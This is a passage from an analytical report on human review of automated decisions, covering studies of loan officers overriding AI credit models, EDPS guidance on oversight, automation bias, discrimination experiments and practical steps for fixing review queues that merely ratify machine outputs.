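| Credit line | ¥200,000 | ¥100,000 |
| Interest rate | 13.8% | 15.8% |
| Amount borrowed | ¥100,000 | ¥50,000 (assumed) |
| Profit | ¥5,933 | ¥3,491 (estimated) |
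| Profit per ¥100 borrowed | ¥5.93 | ¥6.98 |

The researchers assume that a customer with half the credit line would have borrowed half as much. They then attribute the difference in profit to the officer: ¥2,442, or 2.44% of the amount borrowed. But the AI's loan earns more per yuan. If the company could have lent the other ¥50,000 to a similar customer on the AI's terms, following the AI would have earned about ¥6,980, more than the officer's decision did.

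On average, the officers' loans earned 9% more than the AI's would have, but the credit lines were 27% larger, so the officers earned less relative to the amount of credit. Larger loans are a gain if the company has money to spare and too few good customers, which is possible in a competitive market. If money is scarce, the officers may have used it less well than the AI would have.

Larger loans can also be harder to repay, which the calculation doesn't allow for. It assumes that a customer who defaulted on the officer's loan would have defaulted on the AI's smaller one too. Liu, in a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, considers this the most troubling assumption. If an officer doubles a loan and the customer then can't pay, the study should detect the officer's mistake, but the calculation assigns the same default to the AI.

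When the AI would have refused a customer, the researchers estimate profit by assuming that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the average rate. But they still use the repayments of the customer who got the loan, so the estimate doesn't represent what the company would have earned by refusing the loan. The study is therefore better at comparing loan terms than at showing whether the officers were right to approve people the AI had turned down. Overriding a refusal was associated with a larger contribution to profit, but that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences in amount, rate and term.

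### Family support, home provinces and a screen in the meeting room

Chen and colleagues mainly studied when officers did better or worse relative to the AI, and their evidence on this is stronger than their evidence on the average effect. The changes below are in percentage points of the amount lent.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Change in officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25% | +0.4 |
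| Comment discusses the business's prospects | 14% | +0.2 |
| Comment mentions family support | 13% | +0.5 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +0.4 |
| Existing client or acquaintance recommended the borrower | 34% | +0.2 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5% | −1.0 |
| Employee handling the application works in a remote area | 13% | −0.6 |
| Officer is behind on approvals that day | 41% | −0.7 |
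| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38% | −1.5 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | 18% | −0.5 |
| Approval at a peak hour | 26% | −0.2 |
| Approval around a public holiday | 5% | −0.4 |

The first five rows are the researchers' measures of soft information. One officer noted that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another explained that a customer's debts had risen because of a house renovation, now complete. The AI had data on the debts but apparently not on the renovation.

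Personal ties had the opposite effect. Officers added a percentage point less on loans to borrowers from their own province, perhaps because they were too lenient. This was despite the connection being loose and the possibility that it helped them learn more about the borrower. The company assigned applications at random, so officers couldn't have chosen customers from home, which makes this result more convincing than most of the others.

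Sales pressure affected many more loans. The number of approvals was an important target, and a large screen in the meeting room showed everyone's progress in real time. An officer counted as behind if he or she had approved fewer loans by a given time of day than was typical the week before. Officers are also supposed to visit the employees who prepare applications, to stop them from hiding a customer's bad record, but they probably visit those in remote areas less often.

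The researchers attribute the last two rows to mental fatigue. Officers did slightly worse between 10 and 11 in the morning and between 4 and 5 in the afternoon, when they approved the most loans. They may have been tired, but they may also have been rushing.

Two other rows are supposed to capture *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does better. One officer told the researchers that "we have better judgement than the model". The AI should have an advantage when a customer has several debts, and officers did much worse on those loans. The researchers also treat asking for documents again as a sign of distrust, but an auditor might see it as an independent check of the case. The association also weakened and lost statistical significance when the researchers considered all the circumstances together.

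The results on soft information and incentives held up better than those on aversion and fatigue. When the researchers assumed that customers would have borrowed the same amount under the AI's limit, if it allowed that much, all three incentive measures remained significant, as did two of the five for soft information and one of the four for aversion and fatigue. A different statistical approach also left only one of the four aversion and fatigue measures significant.

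### The change in July 2024

Until mid-2024 the company had no formal policy for assessing its officers, who received a fixed salary and a bonus. On 1 July it began to give equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their loans from the previous 12 months.

In the second half of the year, comments about business prospects and family support were associated with larger gains than before. Home ties and remote areas no longer had a significant negative effect. These changes are roughly consistent with officers starting to care more about whether customers repaid.

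But falling behind on approvals did more harm under the new policy than before. Half the assessment was still based on volume, so an officer who was behind had to catch up while worrying about defaults too. Both measures of algorithm aversion also had a more negative effect, and signs of fatigue appeared only in the second half. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers relied less on the AI and found decisions more tiring once quality counted.

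Their comparison can't show that the policy caused any of this, because the policy applied to every officer at once. At about the same time, the company separated the department that approved loans from the one that brought in customers. The same executive had run both, and splitting them could by itself have made officers less eager to approve weak applications.

### The applications nobody can see

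The sample holds only approved loans. According to the researchers, privacy law doesn't allow the company to keep information about applicants it rejects.

The 61% is therefore the share of approved loans that the AI had recommended refusing, not the share of the AI's refusals that officers overturned. That second share, the override rate, also depends on how many applicants the AI recommended refusing in total. If 609 of 1,000 approved loans went against the AI, and it had recommended refusing 700 applicants in total, officers overturned 87% of its refusals. If it had recommended refusing 6,090, they overturned 10%.

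The company told the researchers that officers rarely reject an applicant the AI approves. If so, the missing cases are mostly ones in which the officer and the AI both rejected the applicant. Chen and colleagues argue that leaving these out doesn't affect their conclusions, because the officer didn't change the AI's decision. Liu accepts this for the average effect but not for the results on soft information and incentives. He suggests that the company at least report what share of AI-approved applications its officers rejected. He would worry little if it were under 5%, but would be much more cautious if it were 20% to 30%.

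He expects the missing cases to exaggerate the value of soft information. The comments come only from loans where the officer liked what they heard, so we can't tell from the sample how often a similar story about a supportive family came before a refusal. Incentive problems may be worse than they appear in the figures, because the stricter officers' refusals are missing. The figures on algorithm aversion could be too high or too low, since an officer who distrusts the AI can also refuse good customers it had approved.

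### Why the studies don't contradict each other

The car loan experiment seems to support removing people from the decision, while the other three seem to support keeping them, at least for some cases. Much of the difference comes from what the person knew. The car underwriters priced loans from risk factors that the equation could also use, so they had little to add and could easily apply the same facts less well. The Chinese officers spoke to each applicant, and the suppliers dealt with their customers directly. Indarte doubted from the start that the car loan result would apply to small business lending, where soft information matters more.

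That advantage is narrow. The suppliers' extra discretion improved credit quality only for the most obscure firms, and the benefit disappeared if a firm had even a social media account. A better form could also capture some of what officers know, such as the severance payment in the German study.

Incentives matter just as much. A car underwriter who earns a fee on a contract gains from a cheap loan to a risky customer, while the lender bears most of any loss. A supplier who gives a risky customer more credit bears the loss but also gets the sale. The two overrides could look identical in the data, but only the supplier's is clearly in the lending business's interest. In the Chinese company, the same officers added value when they used what they had learned from the applicant and lost some of that value when they were behind on their approvals. Such losses may result from the lender's bonus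 scheme rather than from its officers' poor judgement.

The studies also measure different outcomes. Jansen and colleagues use profit per dollar lent, while Chen and colleagues use the additional profit from one customer. Only the second measure rewards an underwriter for lending more. The Chinese officers would probably look worse than their AI on the first measure.

Counting correct decisions can give a different answer from measuring profit. Suppose officers approve 100 applicants whom the model would refuse, and 90 repay, so their override precision is 90%. If the lender earns €300 on each repaid loan and loses €3,000 on each default, it makes €27,000 on the 90 and loses €30,000 on the other 10, a net loss of €3,000. If it earns €600 on each repaid loan instead, the same overrides make a net profit of €24,000.

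None of these sums includes the cost to a borrower who should never have got the loan. The Chinese company almost always recovers at least the money it lent, partly because China doesn't allow personal bankruptcy and partly because the company's debt collectors may pressure a borrower's relatives and business contacts. The override still counts as a success if the two daughters end up paying their parent's debt.

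## How to change a review step that only ratifies

Reviewers ratify automated decisions for several reasons, and a change that addresses one may do nothing about another, so it is worth finding the cause before paying for training or new software. For example, if a loan officer approves weak applications because a screen in the meeting room shows that he is behind target, he needs a different target, and training him to distrust the model wouldn't help.

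### Finding what the reviewer lacks

The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a way to change the machine's decision, the information to evaluate it, the freedom to act on that evaluation, and intentions that suit the job. The EDPS separately asks that reviewers have enough time. Someone repairing a queue therefore needs to find out whether reviewers lack information, time, authority or a reason to disagree. Seeded cases can help to distinguish these causes if the tester varies the conditions in which reviewers see the cases.

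| What is missing | Sign | Matching change |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Reviewers miss seeded errors even without the machine's output and with no time limit, but find them once they get another document | Add the document to the screen, or let reviewers contact the person |
| Time | They find the errors when nobody is counting cases, but miss them on an ordinary shift | Send fewer cases or hire more reviewers |
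| Authority | Their notes express doubt but the final decision follows the machine, or managers reverse their overrides | Change the software permissions and the approval rules |
| A reason to disagree | They find the errors when the score is hidden or when they know it is a test, but not in ordinary work | Ask for their judgement first, change targets and paperwork, and give feedback |

If reviewers miss the errors even with a complete file and unlimited time, they probably lack skill, and training is the right response.

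A review step can fail for several reasons at once. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the category, but according to the EDPS they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, so more training would have achieved little in their offices.

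Reviewers in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which claimed money back from welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, mainly lacked a reason to disagree with the automated decisions. The EDPS says staff in theory had both the power and the understanding to stop a wrong debt notice. Many approved the notices without proper review because management wanted volume, so a better review screen would not have fixed the problem.

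### Judging before the score appears

Reviewers who have already decided on an answer can't simply adopt the machine's. When a task isn't urgent, the EDPS suggests asking reviewers for their own decision before they see the system's. It mentions radiology, where some hospitals encourage doctors to read an image before they see the AI system's result.

*The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) reports a randomised trial of this order at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small loans to small businesses. A committee decides on each application. It includes the loan officer who visited the business, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists. If the members can't agree, they refer the application to a regional manager or send the officer back for more information, and both are expensive.

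A research assistant sat in on committee meetings in eight branches over four months and randomly assigned each application to one of three groups. For the first group, the committee decided without a credit score, as before. For the second, it saw the score at the start. For the third, it made a provisional decision, then saw the score and could change its decision.

Committees reached a decision on 89% of applications without a score. Giving them a score raised that share by 4.6 percentage points, which cut the number of undecided applications by about two-fifths. In the group that judged before seeing the score, three-quarters of the gain had already appeared in the provisional decisions, when members knew only that a score was coming. They almost never changed those decisions after seeing it.

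The committees can't have learned anything from the score at that stage, and they could have worked out nearly all of what it contained anyway, because the bank calculated it from the same file. Members' bonuses didn't depend on whether they or the regional manager made the decision. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the prospect of a score made members use what they already knew, perhaps because they cared how colleagues would see their judgement.

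This is good evidence that people work harder when they expect a comparison, but weaker evidence that judging first prevents ratification. The trial measured output as the share of applications decided, whether or not the decisions were correct. Default rates didn't differ significantly between the groups. Defaults did fall in the eight branches compared with similar branches elsewhere, but that comparison measures the effect of introducing scores in general. The score was also an estimate of risk, so the committees had no recommended decision to copy.

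Committees kept their provisional decisions. A reviewer who never changes a first answer avoids the machine's errors but also gains nothing when the machine is right. Hiding the score also does little in a queue that contains only flagged cases.

### Showing the machine's reasons

Reasons helped Lu's loan evaluators choose when to disagree, while the retailer's fraud analysts did no better with real explanations than with random ones. Other experiments have also had mixed results. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients and made worse choices when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. It also cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggesting that well-designed explanations can reduce overreliance.

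An explanation of an automated decision is most likely to help if the reviewer can check it against a document such as a payslip. A list of risk factors in red and green mostly shows the system's confidence level. An organisation can test whether its explanations help by showing them with only half of its seeded errors and comparing how often reviewers catch the errors in each half.

### Time and protection for people who disagree

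There is less direct evidence than one might expect that giving reviewers more time helps. The EDPS cites a 2017 paper on aviation, which argues that time pressure can make automation bias worse. But slowing people down didn't improve their detection of rare targets in the experiments by Wolfe and colleagues. Enough time is probably necessary for a proper review but not sufficient.

The Colombian committees spent 16% longer per application when a score was available, about 45 seconds on top of 4.7 minutes, and the extra time went mainly to applications that already took longer than average. A three-minute minimum per case would add as much time to easy cases as to hard ones, and some reviewers would just wait out the time. It seems better to lower the daily target and let reviewers set difficult cases aside.

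Reviewers who override the system need protection from managers who would punish them for it, and from blame if the override turns out badly. The EDPS argues that reviewers can use their judgement only if they don't fear consequences for overriding the system. When something goes wrong, the EDPS wants the organisation to examine alert volumes, procedures and software before blaming the reviewer.

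That protection shouldn't cover every override. An organisation could decide in advance that an override is justified if the reviewer names a fact the machine didn't have, an error in its data, or an exception in the rules. This would cover the German customer with the severance payment but not a bad feeling about an applicant. Managers should judge the override by what the reviewer knew at the time, because one default is weak evidence of a bad decision. They shouldn't set a target for the number of overrides, because Ben could meet it by clearing payments at random.

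### Test cases with feedback

Airport security uses software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage at unpredictable moments, then immediately shows the screener whether they spotted the weapon. The EDPS recommends it as a model for keeping reviewers alert, but gives no figures on how much it improves detection.

The blood-cell experiment by Epping and colleagues suggests that such tests have a drawback, because seeding more targets led to more false alarms as well as fewer misses. A fraud team that seeds many wrong flags can therefore expect its reviewers to clear more real frauds.

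Training can also show reviewers the system's errors before they start work. The EDPS recommends using real cases in which the system failed and cites research that found less automation bias after such exposure. Telling people to be careful is less promising. Green cites a research review in which the bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

### Reviewers who went their own way

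All these changes aim to make reviewers more independent, but independent reviewers don't necessarily make better or fairer decisions. The European Commission's research centre tested this in 2023 with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

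The researchers had 528 people add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could return or keep borrowed money. They then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, among other facts, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models ignored both characteristics. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, with advice from one kind of model or with no advice. Their pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

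The researchers told participants whether their model was fair or generic, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Those participants were still as likely to follow their model as the others were to follow the fair one. Without AI, participants had slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared among those using the fair model and reversed among those using the generic one, who favoured men. The fair model didn't remove bias based on nationality.

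The Commission's accounts of how much people followed the advice fit the same result, although they seem to disagree. A conference abstract, also called *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, reports that people followed the advice in 55% of cases. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), a news article from the same research centre, reports that they "largely ignored" it. With two applicants to choose from, someone who tossed a coin would match the AI half the time. If participants followed the advice in one choice out of ten and tossed a coin in the other nine, they would match it in 55% of cases.

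The coin is a simplification, because participants had their own preferences, some of which the AI's grades also reflected. To separate agreement from influence, the researchers also accounted for the applicants' characteristics, and the AI's grades still affected the choices. Participants mostly decided for themselves, but the advice influenced them enough to turn a small advantage for women into a disadvantage.

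Although an auditor would hardly suspect rubber-stamping at an agreement rate of 55%, most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either model. On average, they earned no more with AI than without it, and their preferences for certain groups influenced their choices about as much in both cases.

Participants had a financial reason to prefer the generic models over the fair ones, because the generic models predicted performance somewhat better (about 92% accuracy compared with 85% on the applicants' data). Real employers can create the same conflict. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants saw themselves as representing their company and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions were right. EU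 Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends override guidelines, continuous monitoring, and giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

### More use, less accuracy

Adding a person can also make people more willing to use a system without improving its results. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, summarises an experiment with 292 students at ETH Zurich in 2021. The students used short profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test, and could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The two sources gave almost identical estimates.

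Students chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its estimate unchanged. When they could adjust the estimate, that share rose by 7 percentage points, and they felt more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the estimates less accurate on average. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and when they did adjust estimates with large errors, they made smaller changes.

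The students saw only short profiles and had never done the task professionally, so the result is weak evidence about investigators who can call a customer. It does apply to a review step where people see the same data as the model and have no training in its errors. Letting such reviewers change the model's decision may mainly reassure them and their managers.

### Green's objection and the case for keeping a person

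Green objects to that reassurance. He argues that rules on human oversight legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can defend a poor algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. The Austrian employment service, for example, praised its jobseeker algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics raised its limitations. Responsibility then falls on frontline staff, who neither designed nor chose the system.

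Green applies the argument to a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and has to be good enough to justify its influence if it does. If officials trust an algorithm only when people frequently override it, they should improve it or stop using it.

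His alternative has two stages. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that it improves human decisions and that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. To produce such evidence, an agency would need a pilot like the one Amsterdam ran before it abandoned Smart Check. Companies have no public approval process, but a bank's board could demand the same evidence.

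Green is too pessimistic about overrides in general. Many of the studies he cites tested laypeople or criminal judges, and he acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. The loan evaluators in Wang and colleagues' experiment also improved on their algorithm. But an organisation can't know in advance whether its staff will do as well, so Green is still right to demand evidence.

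Some reasons to keep a human reviewer also don't depend on average accuracy. An algorithm applies rules set beforehand and can't adapt when a case falls outside them. Green cites the philosophical argument that treating people justly as individuals requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics or context, and research in which people found evaluation by an algorithm dehumanising. He also cites the legal scholar Huq, who doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision.

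The arguments from exceptions and from dignity both support some forms of human review more than others. To handle exceptions, a reviewer must be able to hear about the unusual fact and act on it, which an employee confirming 400 posts a day can't do. Treating people with dignity also requires listening to them, and someone who learns that a human "reviewed" their case for four seconds has reason to feel more insulted than if a computer had decided alone. A few well-equipped reviewers whom people can easily reach would serve both purposes better than employees clicking to confirm every case.

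### The supervisor's advice and the moderation code

In November 2025, researchers presented a voluntary code of conduct for content moderation to European regulators, according to Leibniz-HBI's *New Code of Conduct for Human-Machine Decision-Making Processes in Content Moderation*. Kettemann, Mosene and colleagues (2025) developed its ten principles with input from campaign groups, academics and platforms, and set them out in *Strengthening Trust*. The code overlaps less with the EDPS's advice than one might expect.

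| Question | EDPS | Moderation code |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases need a person? | Depends on context and risk | Possible crimes, ambiguous language such as irony, religious symbols, elections, protests and similar topics |
| How much time? | Enough for the particular task | No minimum per post, but limits on working hours in stressful periods |
| How can reviewers disagree? | By overriding the system without fear of consequences | By correcting or flagging its decisions with a button that feeds into its development |
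| When do they see the output? | After their own judgement, if time allows | Not specified |
| Who tests them? | Outside auditors, planted cases and a second reviewer | No tests of individual moderators, but random checks of what the platform leaves to machines |

The EDPS concentrates on how reviewers work, while the code mostly covers which posts should reach them. A platform that followed only the code could send all the right posts to moderators who confirm every flag in 20 seconds. If it followed only the EDPS, its reviewers might be excellent but never see a sarcastic post that its software removed.

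The code's list of cases would also be hard to apply at scale. Irony and politics account for a large share of what people post, so a platform would need either far more moderators or narrow definitions of both. It would also need software that can detect when it has misclassified a joke, and the EDPS warns against assuming that systems can detect their own limits. The code's proposals on working conditions are more practical. They include psychological support that daily quotas don't restrict, blurred previews of disturbing images and regular supervision. *Better Together* (Stenzel and Kettemann, 2026) criticises narrow approaches to keeping a "human in the loop" and proposes the code as a way to govern the whole interaction.

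The EDPS's advice is easier to test in a queue, but much of the support the EDPS cites comes from aviation, medicine and airport security, so a fraud or moderation team should try each measure on part of the queue first.

### An order of work for repairing a queue

The cheapest checks should come first, along with those that could make later work pointless.

1. **Try to override a case.** Use an ordinary reviewer's account and see whether the decision takes effect. If it doesn't, fix the permissions before anything else.
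2. **Run 50 seeded errors through the queue**, mixed with correct flags. Hide the machine's output in a further set of similar cases. Keep the catch rate as a baseline, and compare the two sets to find the cause.
3. **Fix the machine's repeated errors.** If most wrong flags come from one bad rule, such as Michigan's averaged wages, or one wrongly classified image, correct it at the source. No reviewer should have to catch the same mistake 200 times.
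4. **Match the queue to the hours available.** Measure how long a proper review takes, then decide which cases to leave out and check a random sample of them.
5. **Add the missing facts.** Start with whatever reversed the most decisions on appeal, and let reviewers contact the person concerned.
6. **Remove the penalty for disagreeing.** Require a short reason for agreements as well as overrides, publish the grounds for a justified override, and drop targets that reward volume alone.
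7. **Ask for a judgement before the score** in a random half of cases, and compare catch rates and override precision between the halves.
8. **Give reviewers regular feedback** on seeded cases, including the correct flags they wrongly overturned.
9. **Test again with 50 new errors.** If reviewers caught 5 before and catch 15 now, chance is an unlikely explanation. A rise from 5 to 10 could easily be luck and calls for a larger test. Check overrides by group as well, because reviewers may have become more independent and less fair.

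If the catch rate still hasn't improved, the organisation should stop presenting the step as a safeguard. It can then treat the decisions as automated, with the legal duties that follow, and move its reviewers to appeals and unusual cases, where they may be useful.
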